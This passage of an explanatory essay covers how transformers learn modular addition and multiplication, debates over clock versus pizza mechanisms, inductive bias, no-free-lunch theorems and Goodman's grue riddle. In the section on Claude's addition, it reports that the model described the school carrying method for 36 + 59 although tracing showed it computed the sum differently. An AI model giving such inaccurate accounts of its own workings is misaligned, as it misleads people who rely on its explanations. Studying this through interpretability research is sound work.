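sine of the total = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. The network can score each hour by the cosine of the angle between that hour and the point, then choose the hour with the highest score. Hour 2 scores 1, hours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and hour 8, on the opposite side, scores −1, so the answer is 2.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

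Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this procedure in a small one-layer transformer (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which is called addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training examples, long after it had memorised them. This delay is known as grokking.

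The network received each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input marked 14 as the number after 13. Its designers had not specified that the numbers have an order, or that they form a circle in which the first number follows the last.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first turns the inputs a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb, where w is 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency. It gives the number of times that the points for 0, 1, 2 and so on go round the circle before they return to the start. The network then combines the cosines and sines as in the clock example:

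cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But with 113 points on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high. At a frequency of 1, an answer that is one too high scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5. An answer that is one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

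Nanda and colleagues first showed that the network's internal numbers fit this description. The numbers representing the inputs rise and fall in regular waves, mostly at six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of these. The scoring formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Most of the processing after attention takes place in 512 neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. For 433 of these neurons, a single-frequency curve closely fits the output.

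The researchers then altered the network and measured how its error changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with values calculated from the fitted curves, the error rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. When they removed the ten components that the formula needs, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, from the neurons' combined output, the error rose to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

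A lookup table would not respond this way, because deleting the waves at five of the 56 possible frequencies would have no special effect on a list of memorised answers. The description is approximate, since 79 neurons don't fit it well. But the network did better when the researchers removed what the description leaves out, so much of that seems to be noise.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same trigonometric formulas in a transformer that generates images. The model receives pictures of two letters that stand for numbers and draws the letter that stands for their sum.

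### The same code learns to multiply

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, kept the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues but trained the network to multiply modulo 113 rather than add. The network memorised its training examples and later reached 100 per cent accuracy on the unseen pairs.

Earlier researchers had found no comparable order in networks trained on multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warned that exact analysis would be hard for operations other than addition. Nguyen reports that this paper found waves of all frequencies in networks that multiply, with no small set standing out. He argues that the order was there but the researchers missed it because they had listed the numbers in the wrong sequence.

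The idea is the one behind a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths. Multiplication modulo 7 shows how it works. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, so each has its own exponent. For example, 2 has exponent 2 and 6 has exponent 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their exponents to get 5 and looking up the number with exponent 5, which is also 5. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5.

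The powers of 3 modulo 113 include every number from 1 to 112. When Nguyen listed these numbers by exponent instead of size, four frequencies stood out in the way the network represented its inputs. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were ordered by size. The network appears to add exponents on a circle, although nobody had given it any information about exponents.

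Nguyen's rearrangement of the numbers follows from the mathematics of the task. He didn't choose it to suit the network, unlike the person who created a pattern by pairing temperatures with sums, and he reports similar patterns for ten different prime numbers. The evidence is still weaker than for addition, because the paper reports no experiments that removed or altered parts of the network. He also found the mechanism in only about 80 per cent of training runs with different random starting points, so it is unclear what the other networks do.

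### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also solve the addition task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, in which the weight that attention gives a token depends on the input. In the other, every token always got the same weight, so attention could add the representations of the two numbers but not multiply them. The method that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock", requires multiplication.

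The second network nevertheless learned to add. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it uses what they call the "pizza" method, which takes the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock it works like this:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 | 2 |
| 9 + 5 | 270° and 150° | 210° | 0.5 | 2 |
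| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 | 2 |
| 11 + 5 | 330° and 150° | none | 0 | 4 |

The directions 30° and 210° are opposite each other, so the midpoints for 1 + 1 and 9 + 5 lie on one line through the centre. Midpoints for sums with a different answer lie on a different line. The network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which is like finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. Neurons can do this easily because it requires absolute values but no multiplication. But the midpoints for 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 are both exactly at the centre, so the method can't distinguish these sums.

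On the pizza account, unlike the clock account, each score contains an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. Once the researchers had isolated a single circle in the second network, the formula with this factor accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent. With only that circle, the network got 33 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it got 91 per cent right, because inputs opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The standard transformer, also cut down to three circles, still got every sum right.

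Zhong and colleagues then built networks between these two extremes by mixing fixed and adjustable attention. The networks they classified were mostly pizzas below a certain share of adjustable attention and mostly clocks above it. This threshold was higher for wider networks.

Zhong and colleagues could classify only a minority of their networks in this way. Clean circles of numbers appeared in 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left those networks for later analysis. Modular addition is the best-understood case of a learned algorithm, but even here the familiar diagrams describe the networks that were easiest to interpret.

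### Do researchers find the algorithm they thought of?

Nanda and colleagues had to guess that the network used waves before they could test whether it did. If several algorithms would pass the tests, the one researchers report may depend on which they thought of first. Schiffman (2026) writes in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that "training selects for behavior, not circuitry".

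This has probably happened at least once. *Neural networks learn representation theory*, a 2023 workshop paper by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, extended the circle method to other operations, including combining two ways of reordering a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) continued this work and examined whether different networks learn the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later team studied networks trained on reordering under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Those networks sorted the possible reorderings into groups, which they used to narrow down the answer.

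McCracken and colleagues think that networks which add also narrow down the answer in this way. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if smaller numbers share no factor greater than 1, the remainders for each of them determine the remainder for their product. On the 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

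113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. A neuron responds when the answer is in a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer is the number that is in all of them. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern. They also found that the first layer of both clock and pizza networks consists largely of the same simple neurons, whose input is the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b.

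Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. They took two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as the pizza account predicts, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

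This evidence counts against the claim that the standard transformer multiplies the two inputs before they reach the neurons. It doesn't refute the finding that the neurons output cosines and sines of a + b, which Nanda and colleagues supported by removing and replacing those terms. It also doesn't account for the different error patterns that Zhong and colleagues observed when they reduced each network to a few circles. The "clock" and "pizza" networks may be more alike than their names suggest and still compute their final scores differently.

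If the neurons receive only sums, the network must turn those sums into the products in the trigonometric formulas. Squaring would do this, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy. The network's neurons don't square their inputs, but setting negative values to zero can have a similar effect. Each neuron therefore produces the useful product along with unwanted terms.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a network limits the effect of the unwanted terms. They studied a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, that learned to add modulo 23. Neurons that share a frequency have peaks spread evenly round the circle, so much of their noise cancels out when the network adds up their contributions. He and colleagues compare this to majority voting, because the neurons are individually unreliable but together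 single out the correct sum. They trained the network mainly on all 529 possible sums, so those runs show how such a network computes its answers but not whether it would have got unseen sums right.

McCracken and colleagues compare the different mechanisms to two programs that search a graph in the same order, one using a linked list and the other a queue. Whether these are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. "It narrows down the answer with several circles" and "it takes midpoints and finds the slice" can both be true of one network, just as "she drove to work" and "she took the ring road" can both be true of one journey. Two descriptions conflict only if they imply different results for some intervention.

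Researchers can still disagree about which algorithm a network has learned, even after intervening on it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the same causal test. Confidence in one algorithm therefore has to come from tests that the alternatives would fail, such as the sums that a pizza network should get wrong.

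Schiffman tried to avoid guessing the algorithm in advance. His method searches a network's internal activity for a small set of dimensions that matter to the output, then checks that the network fails without them and works with them alone. He applied it to three transformers with different random starting points, all trained to add modulo 53. Within the dimensions it found, he looked for a single linear operation, meaning a fixed recipe of multiplying and adding, that turns the representation of each number into that of the next. The best-fitting operation was irregular before the networks could handle unseen sums and a set of rotations afterward, although Schiffman had not designed the method to look for circles.

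Because the method fits a linear operation, it is almost guaranteed to find circles if the fit is good. Adding 1 fifty-three times modulo 53 leads back to the starting number, and any linear operation that does this exactly, with no wasted step, must consist of rotations and perhaps a part that stays fixed. The discovery is that one linear operation fits well, which was not guaranteed and was not true earlier in training.

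The three networks used different frequencies, so in that sense they did not learn exactly the same thing. Extended training with a penalty on large weights made these differences less important, because the networks kept adding frequencies until they used nearly all 26 available ones. Schiffman found a clearer case of shared structure in three other transformers, which he trained to predict a sequence generated by fixed probabilities. Their weights were almost unrelated, yet each network relied on three of its 64 dimensions, and the activity in those dimensions matched almost perfectly across the networks after a change of coordinates.

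Whether the clock or the pizza is the better description makes little difference to the question of whether training produces algorithms that nobody wrote, because the programmers wrote neither. Every serious candidate represents the numbers as waves and combines evidence from several frequencies, and none is a list of memorised sums. The uncertainty matters more for predicting how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions, since the candidates may fail in different cases.

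### How Claude adds

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds two-digit numbers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from features that people can interpret, then traced how those features influenced one another.

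For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer as somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This partly resembles the proposal of McCracken and colleagues, since each path leaves several possible answers and only one fits both.

A network can store some answers and still run an algorithm that uses them. The path for the last digits works like a small lookup table, but it is only part of the process. A child who adds on paper also relies on memorised answers, the 100 sums of single digits, and combines them with a procedure for carrying to add any of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers.

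When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to produce the right number. Predicting text doesn't require the explanation to match the computation, so the model's own account is poor evidence of the algorithm it runs.

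Their account of addition is also less secure than the one for the small transformers. The substitute model only partly reproduces the original, and the researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

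## What the training examples leave undecided

Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on about 3,830 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and it went on to answer nearly all the others correctly. The examples did not determine those answers, since a vast number of other rules fit all 3,830 and give wrong answers elsewhere. Ruling out every such rule would have required examples of all 12,769 sums.

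### Six kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate the problem. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose someone has tried six of the eight kinds. All four cold kinds tasted bad, and both hot, dull kinds tasted good. Only the hot, bright kinds remain, and four rules fit everything so far:

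| Rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty when hot | tasty | tasty |
| Tasty when hot and dull | not tasty | not tasty |
| Tasty when hot, unless bright and reeking | tasty | not tasty |
| Tasty when hot, unless bright and odourless | not tasty | tasty |

For each untried kind, two of the four rules predict a good bowl and the other two a bad one. Trying one more kind eliminates two rules, but the remaining two make opposite predictions about the last kind. Most people would probably choose "tasty when hot" because it is the simplest rule, but the other three fit the six bowls equally well.

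The numbers are much larger for the sums. Training left out roughly 8,900 pairs, and each could have any of 113 answers without contradicting the examples. The number of rules that fit the examples therefore has more than 18,000 digits. For any one missing pair, only one in 113 of these rules gives the right answer.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. In the simplest version, if every possible rule has equal weight, every learner gets half of the unseen yes/no cases right on average. A learner that predicts that both hot, bright bowls are tasty is right about both under one of the four rules, about one under two of them, and about neither under the last. That averages to a half, as it does for any other pair of predictions.

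Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Programmers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, holding back some of the examples and picking the method that does best on them. On Wolpert's reading, picking the method that does worst is just as well justified. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz called Wolpert's theorems "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Hume had argued only that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past, whereas the theorems appear to show that expecting this gives a learner no advantage.

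The result depends on giving every rule equal weight, which makes each untried bowl a coin toss whatever the earlier bowls were like. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, critics pointed out in 1995 that this is the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. Schurz thinks that anyone who adopts this neutral-sounding weighting is strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

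Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) add in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data look nothing like what we would see if every labelling were equally likely. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself, so almost no dataset would compress well under that assumption. Yet the researchers compressed the labels of many real datasets far below their original size. They conclude that the no free lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build learning systems.

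Wolpert never claimed that all methods do equally well in practice. He asked people who favour a method to prove formally that it suits the real world, and noted that as many of the possible ways of weighting the rules favour one method as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must first justify his own weighting, and also the idea that an objective chance process generates learning problems. This seems right as a reply to Wolpert, but it doesn't answer Hume, because the compressible datasets are ones that people have already collected, and expecting the next one to be compressible is itself an induction.

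These objections do not apply to a weaker theorem, whose proof needs no weighting of worlds. For any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, there is a possible world in which it does badly and some other procedure does well. Whatever the procedure predicts for the hot, bright bowls, the opposite is true in some possible world, and a procedure that always makes those opposite predictions succeeds there.

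### Goodman's riddle

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about words. He defined "grue" to describe things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If the date is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines until January.

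A language with "grue" is no more complex in itself than ours, even though "grue" seems artificial to us because its definition includes a date. Goodman imagined people who grow up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before New Year's Day, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

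Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the riddle as a problem about how to describe induction. Even if past patterns were guaranteed to continue, we would still need to know which patterns count. Someone with a single word for "hot and dull" could state the second oatmeal rule as briefly as the first.

The waves in Nguyen's multiplication network appeared only when he listed its inputs by exponent, which shows that this puzzle is about more than odd vocabulary. Whether something looks simple depends on the terms used to describe it, and for a network those terms depend on what its layers can easily compute.

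### Learning relative to an assumption

Critical rationalists take such results to support the claim that nobody can learn from data alone. Miller makes the same point without mathematics when he argues that a pigeon's experience fits any number of generalisations. People who build learning machines agree on this point. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the central insight of machine learning is that every mechanical learner has an inductive bias, meaning something that leads it to select one rule over another when both fit the examples.

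They also distinguish two ways to think of a learning algorithm. The first treats it as a procedure that takes in only data, in which case its bias is a hidden part of it that needs a defence. But many standard algorithms also take in a model, which is a set of rules that the user has decided to consider. The algorithm can then be faulted only if it does badly relative to that set.

Suppose the user considers only rules that depend on at most one feature. There are eight of them: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each of the three features. Three bowls can then be enough to single out one rule. If a cold, dull, odourless bowl and a cold, bright, reeking bowl are bad, and a hot, dull, odourless bowl is good, only "tasty when hot" fits all three. If the right rule is among the eight, an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes will find it, while one that picks the rule with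 the most mistakes will not. That is a reason to prefer the first algorithm without assuming that induction works in general.

But it doesn't justify considering only one-feature rules. If oatmeal is tasty only when hot and dull, the learner will fit all six bowls perfectly and be wrong about the other two. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification, however simple its rules.

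This account fits a transformer less well than it fits the oatmeal learner. No one gives a transformer a list of permitted rules, and its architecture allows far more rules than its training examples could ever eliminate. Most of its bias is a tendency to learn some rules rather than others, and researchers have had to discover those tendencies by experiment.

### Where the bias comes from

The one-weight network could learn to triple its input but not to add two to it. With a second weight, its rule becomes y = ux + v, and it can learn to do either. Any weights that add up to 3 now fit the single training example, x = 1 and y = 3.

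Which of these rules the network learns depends on where it starts. The slope of the error is 2x(ux + v − y) for u and 2(ux + v − y) for v. These are equal when x is 1, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount:

| Starting weights (u, v) | Final weights (u, v) | Learned rule | Prediction for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | y = 1.5x + 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2, −1 | 3, 0 | y = 3x | 6 |
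| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | y = x + 2 | 4 |

The same code and example can produce a network that triples, a network that adds two, or something in between. The training method also affects the result. Starting from 0 and 0, a method that adjusted only u would arrive at tripling.

Programmers often penalize large weights, a practice known as weight decay, commonly by adding a small multiple of u² + v² to the error. Among the weights that fit the example, 1.5 and 1.5 have the smallest sum of squares, 4.5, compared with 5 for adding two and 9 for tripling. With a slight penalty and enough training, training from any of the three starting points ends near 1.5 and 1.5.

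The architecture can exclude some rules altogether, as the form y = ux + v excludes squaring. For example, a network that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23 first sums the representations of its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. In one run, they trained it on three quarters of the possible sums. Once it had memorised these, it also got an unseen sum right if the training set contained the same two numbers in reverse order, and it got all the other unseen sums wrong.

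An architecture can also make some rules easier to reach than others. For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, s and t, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if us + vt + b is above zero. If u and v can each be 1 or −1, and b can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, there are 16 settings, and there are also 16 possible rules for two yes/no inputs. Four settings always give yes, four always give no, eight rules get one setting each, and six rules get none. A setting chosen at random would give a constant answer half the time, although only two of the 16 rules are constant.

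### The preference for simple rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on a larger scale in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used fully connected networks, which are plainer than transformers. Each network had ten layers and seven yes/no inputs, so there were 128 possible cases. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each untrained network computed. They counted a rule as simple if its list of 128 answers compressed well.

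They then trained networks on 64 of the cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the unseen cases, as the no-free-lunch argument implies. The trained networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple.

The researchers weakened the preference for simple rules to find out whether it was responsible. They did this by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complicated rules more common in networks of this type. These networks also reached zero errors on the training cases, but they did significantly worse than the original ones on unseen cases when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. The experiment is valuable because earlier researchers had usually been unable to change the preference,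 so they couldn't rule out that some other property of the networks explained their success.

Even with the weakened preference, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule. This was not enough, because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks that did well, the probability of any particular rule roughly halved with each extra bit, so the two effects cancelled out. When the probability falls more slowly than this, complicated rules are together more likely than simple ones.

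Experiments suggest that transformers also favor simple rules. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured sensitivity, the probability that changing one randomly chosen input changes the answer. A rule picked at random from all possible rules has a sensitivity of about a half. Transformers with random weights mostly computed rules with far lower sensitivity. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, showed a weaker tendency, although the gap narrowed with the starting weights that programmers normally use.

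The researchers also trained both kinds of network on 1,000 randomly labelled strings of 40 bits. Both memorised the labels, but the transformers learned rules with much lower sensitivity. The labels had no pattern to discover, so the difference must come from the networks and how they train.

Goldblum and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generate binary sequences of ten symbols. These copies produced repetitive sequences exponentially more often than irregular ones, and trained copies showed a stronger preference for repetition. In GPT-3, a much larger successor, the probability of a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. For example, the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 comes from the short formula (2 + i) × i. The GPT-3 result is weaker evidence about the architecture, because human text may have taught the model to expect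 simple sequences.

"Simple" has slightly different meanings in these experiments, and the difference can matter. The oatmeal rules "tasty when hot" and "tasty when hot and dull" both have a sensitivity of one third, while the other two rules that fit the six bowls have a sensitivity of five twelfths. A preference for low sensitivity would therefore eliminate those other two but leave the first two tied, and the tied rules disagree about both untried bowls. A preference for rules with the fewest features would choose "tasty when hot".

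### Rules that transformers find hard

A bias that helps a model learn some rules must hinder it with others. Parity asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so its sensitivity is 1, the highest possible. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that several teams found that transformers struggle to learn parity, although suitable weights exist for strings of limited length. The same transformers did very well when the answer depended on the parity of only four bits out of 40, so that changing any of the other 36 made no difference. LSTMs, which cope better with full parity, failed to generalise on this task.

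Transformers have trouble learning parity even though a programmer can write a parity checker in one short line, so they aren't simply biased toward whatever has a short program. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well. In Goodman's terms, parity is a grue-like word in a transformer's vocabulary.

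Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found another kind of failure. They trained transformers on examples with correct labels but with some input bits flipped at random, then tested them on inputs without errors. Suppose the true answer is yes only for the input 111, and each bit has a 25 per cent chance of flipping. When the network receives 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 0.42, so "no" is the better guess even then. The best rule for the noisy inputs is therefore to say no every time, which is simpler than the true rule but gives the wrong answer for 111 when the input has no errors.

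The researchers tested randomly generated rules, each depending on a few bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but typically failed on clean ones. Peters and colleagues say this happens because the best rule for noisy data is usually simpler than the true rule, and transformers tend to favour the simpler of two rules that fit about equally well.

This weakness had not shown up on two popular test problems, parity and majority votes among an odd number of bits, because for both the true rule is also the best one for noisy inputs. Transformers learned sparse versions of both. On the majority problems, at modest noise levels, the typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs.

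### What the starting weights decide

He et al. worked out in detail how the starting weights affect a network that learns to add modulo 23. Such a network uses waves that can have any of 11 frequencies. At the start, each neuron's random weights mix all 11. The strengths of these frequencies grow in parallel during training, and each neuron usually ends up with only one frequency.

The winning frequency tends to start out relatively strong, with the wave in the neuron's input weights nearly in step with the wave in its output weights. Strong, well-aligned waves also grow faster, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and they proved that it occurs in an idealised network with very small starting weights.

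With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, every frequency wins the lottery in at least one neuron. Different starting weights therefore change which neurons handle each frequency, but not how the network as a whole adds. The outcome varies more when a network uses only some of the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five out of 56, and Schiffman's three transformers, which had different random starting points, used different ones. A similar lottery may explain this, though the proof doesn't cover transformers.

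Judging by Zhong and colleagues' experiments with fixed and adjustable attention, whether a model learns the "clock" or "pizza" version of the algorithm seems to depend more on its architecture.

All these networks eventually give the same answers, so the starting weights affect only how they compute those answers. But in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the starting weights also affected the answers. When they trained 1,000 networks from different random starts on the same 64 cases, the networks learned many different rules for the other 64.

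Grokking shows particularly clearly how little the training examples determine. In the run with three quarters of the sums, He and colleagues' network fitted all its examples well before it could answer the rest. By the end of training it still fitted them, but it had also corrected nearly all its answers to the sums it had seen in neither order, even though the examples had stayed the same. He and colleagues attribute much of this change to the penalty on large weights, which they say kept shrinking the weaker frequencies in each neuron until only clean waves remained.

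### Did the designers put the knowledge in?

If the examples don't determine the rule and the bias settles which rule is learned, one might conclude that the designers supplied the rule after all, since they chose the architecture, the starting weights, the training method and the penalty. Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in would then be true of transformers in a more damaging sense.

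The earlier test for explicit programming, training the same code on different data, also applies to the bias. Nguyen reused the architecture and settings that had produced a network that adds, changed the training data, and got a network that multiplies. The bias was the same in both cases, so it cannot have contained the rule for addition. Similarly, a preference for rules with few features leads to "tasty when hot" after one set of bowls and to "tasty when it doesn't reek" after another. The preference is not about heat or smell, but without it (or some other bias) the six bowls would not have led to any rule.

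The test can also show that a feature came from the designers. A network built by He and colleagues treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 alike whatever its training data, so it could never learn to subtract, since 3 − 8 and 8 − 3 have different answers. Its architecture supplied a fact about addition, that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Whether a bias amounts to programming therefore has to be decided separately for each feature.

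Designers could also build in knowledge indirectly, by trying many architectures and keeping the one that does best. Goldblum and colleagues calculated how much difference this can make. If someone picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the winner's true error rate is within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. Choosing among 100 million models takes only about 27 yes/no decisions, whereas writing out the missing answers for the sums modulo 113 would take about 61,000.

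This rules out a hidden list of answers but not a hidden rule, because the rule "add and take the remainder" is very short. Stronger evidence is that the same design works on unrelated problems. Goldblum and colleagues took networks built for images and trained them on tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, with each entry treated as a pixel. The networks still generalised well, and their preference for simple rules accounted for nearly all of this.

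The designers of the transformer could hardly have intended its bias, since nobody had measured it when they introduced the architecture in 2017. Five years later, Bhattamishra and colleagues were still asking why transformers worked so well in practice when they seemed less capable than older networks on several formal tests. People had chosen the bias in the sense that they had chosen the code that produces it, but they did not know what the bias was.

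### Predicting the rule before training

Mingard and colleagues predicted well how complex the learned rules would be after training. They recorded how often untrained networks compute rules of each complexity, then multiplied that frequency by an estimate of how likely the best rules of that complexity were to fit the training examples. But knowing a rule's complexity doesn't identify the rule, and the prediction required sampling millions of networks, even though each had only seven inputs.

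The analysis by He and colleagues is more specific, since it predicts from the starting weights which frequency each neuron will adopt. But it depends on years of earlier work showing that the network uses waves. Without knowing that, a researcher would not have known what to look for in the starting weights.

Even when a language model does extremely well on new text, much about what it has learned remains undecided. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string obeys two rules: it has equal numbers of each letter, and no "a" comes after a "b". They then gave the transformers beginnings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule, and checked whether the finished strings would still obey the first.

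The training data contain nothing about such beginnings, so a network can complete them in any way without affecting its test error. On average over 20 random starts, the transformers balanced the letters in 43.7 per cent of cases, while untrained ones never did. The researchers also trained one version with additional examples that encouraged balancing and another with examples that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same minimal test error but behaved very differently on the forbidden beginnings.

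Researchers also disagree about which part of the bias matters most. Goldblum and colleagues think it is mainly the architecture, citing networks that generalised well even though their weights were found without gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues likewise find that randomly sampling weights predicts the main results of training in small networks. But they suspect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds, which don't show up in an untrained network. Running the same code on the same data with the same random numbers gives the exact rule, but that means carrying out the training.

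## Whether training is induction or guessing and testing

The training of a network fits parts of both the inductivist and the critical rationalist accounts of learning. It looks like induction because the network starts with examples and ends with a rule that also covers other cases. But the first weights are set at random, independently of the examples, and training repeatedly replaces weights that produce errors, which looks like guessing and testing. Philosophers have defended both descriptions, although they agree about the calculations involved.

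### Is there an induction machine?

John F. Allen, in *BioEssays*, used Popper's philosophy to argue that "There is no induction machine" and that looking for one would waste resources. Gillies replied to him in *Popper and computer induction* (2001). Gillies had already argued, in *Artificial intelligence and scientific method* (1996), that programs which learn rules from data show that induction exists. Machine learning then changed so much that Gillies and Gillies, in *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy of Science from the 1990s to 2020* (2020), asked how far his conclusions still held.

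Miller rejects Gillies's argument. He proposes calling a step an inference if rules constrain it and a guess if they don't, and he holds that no procedure we can identify generates conjectures.

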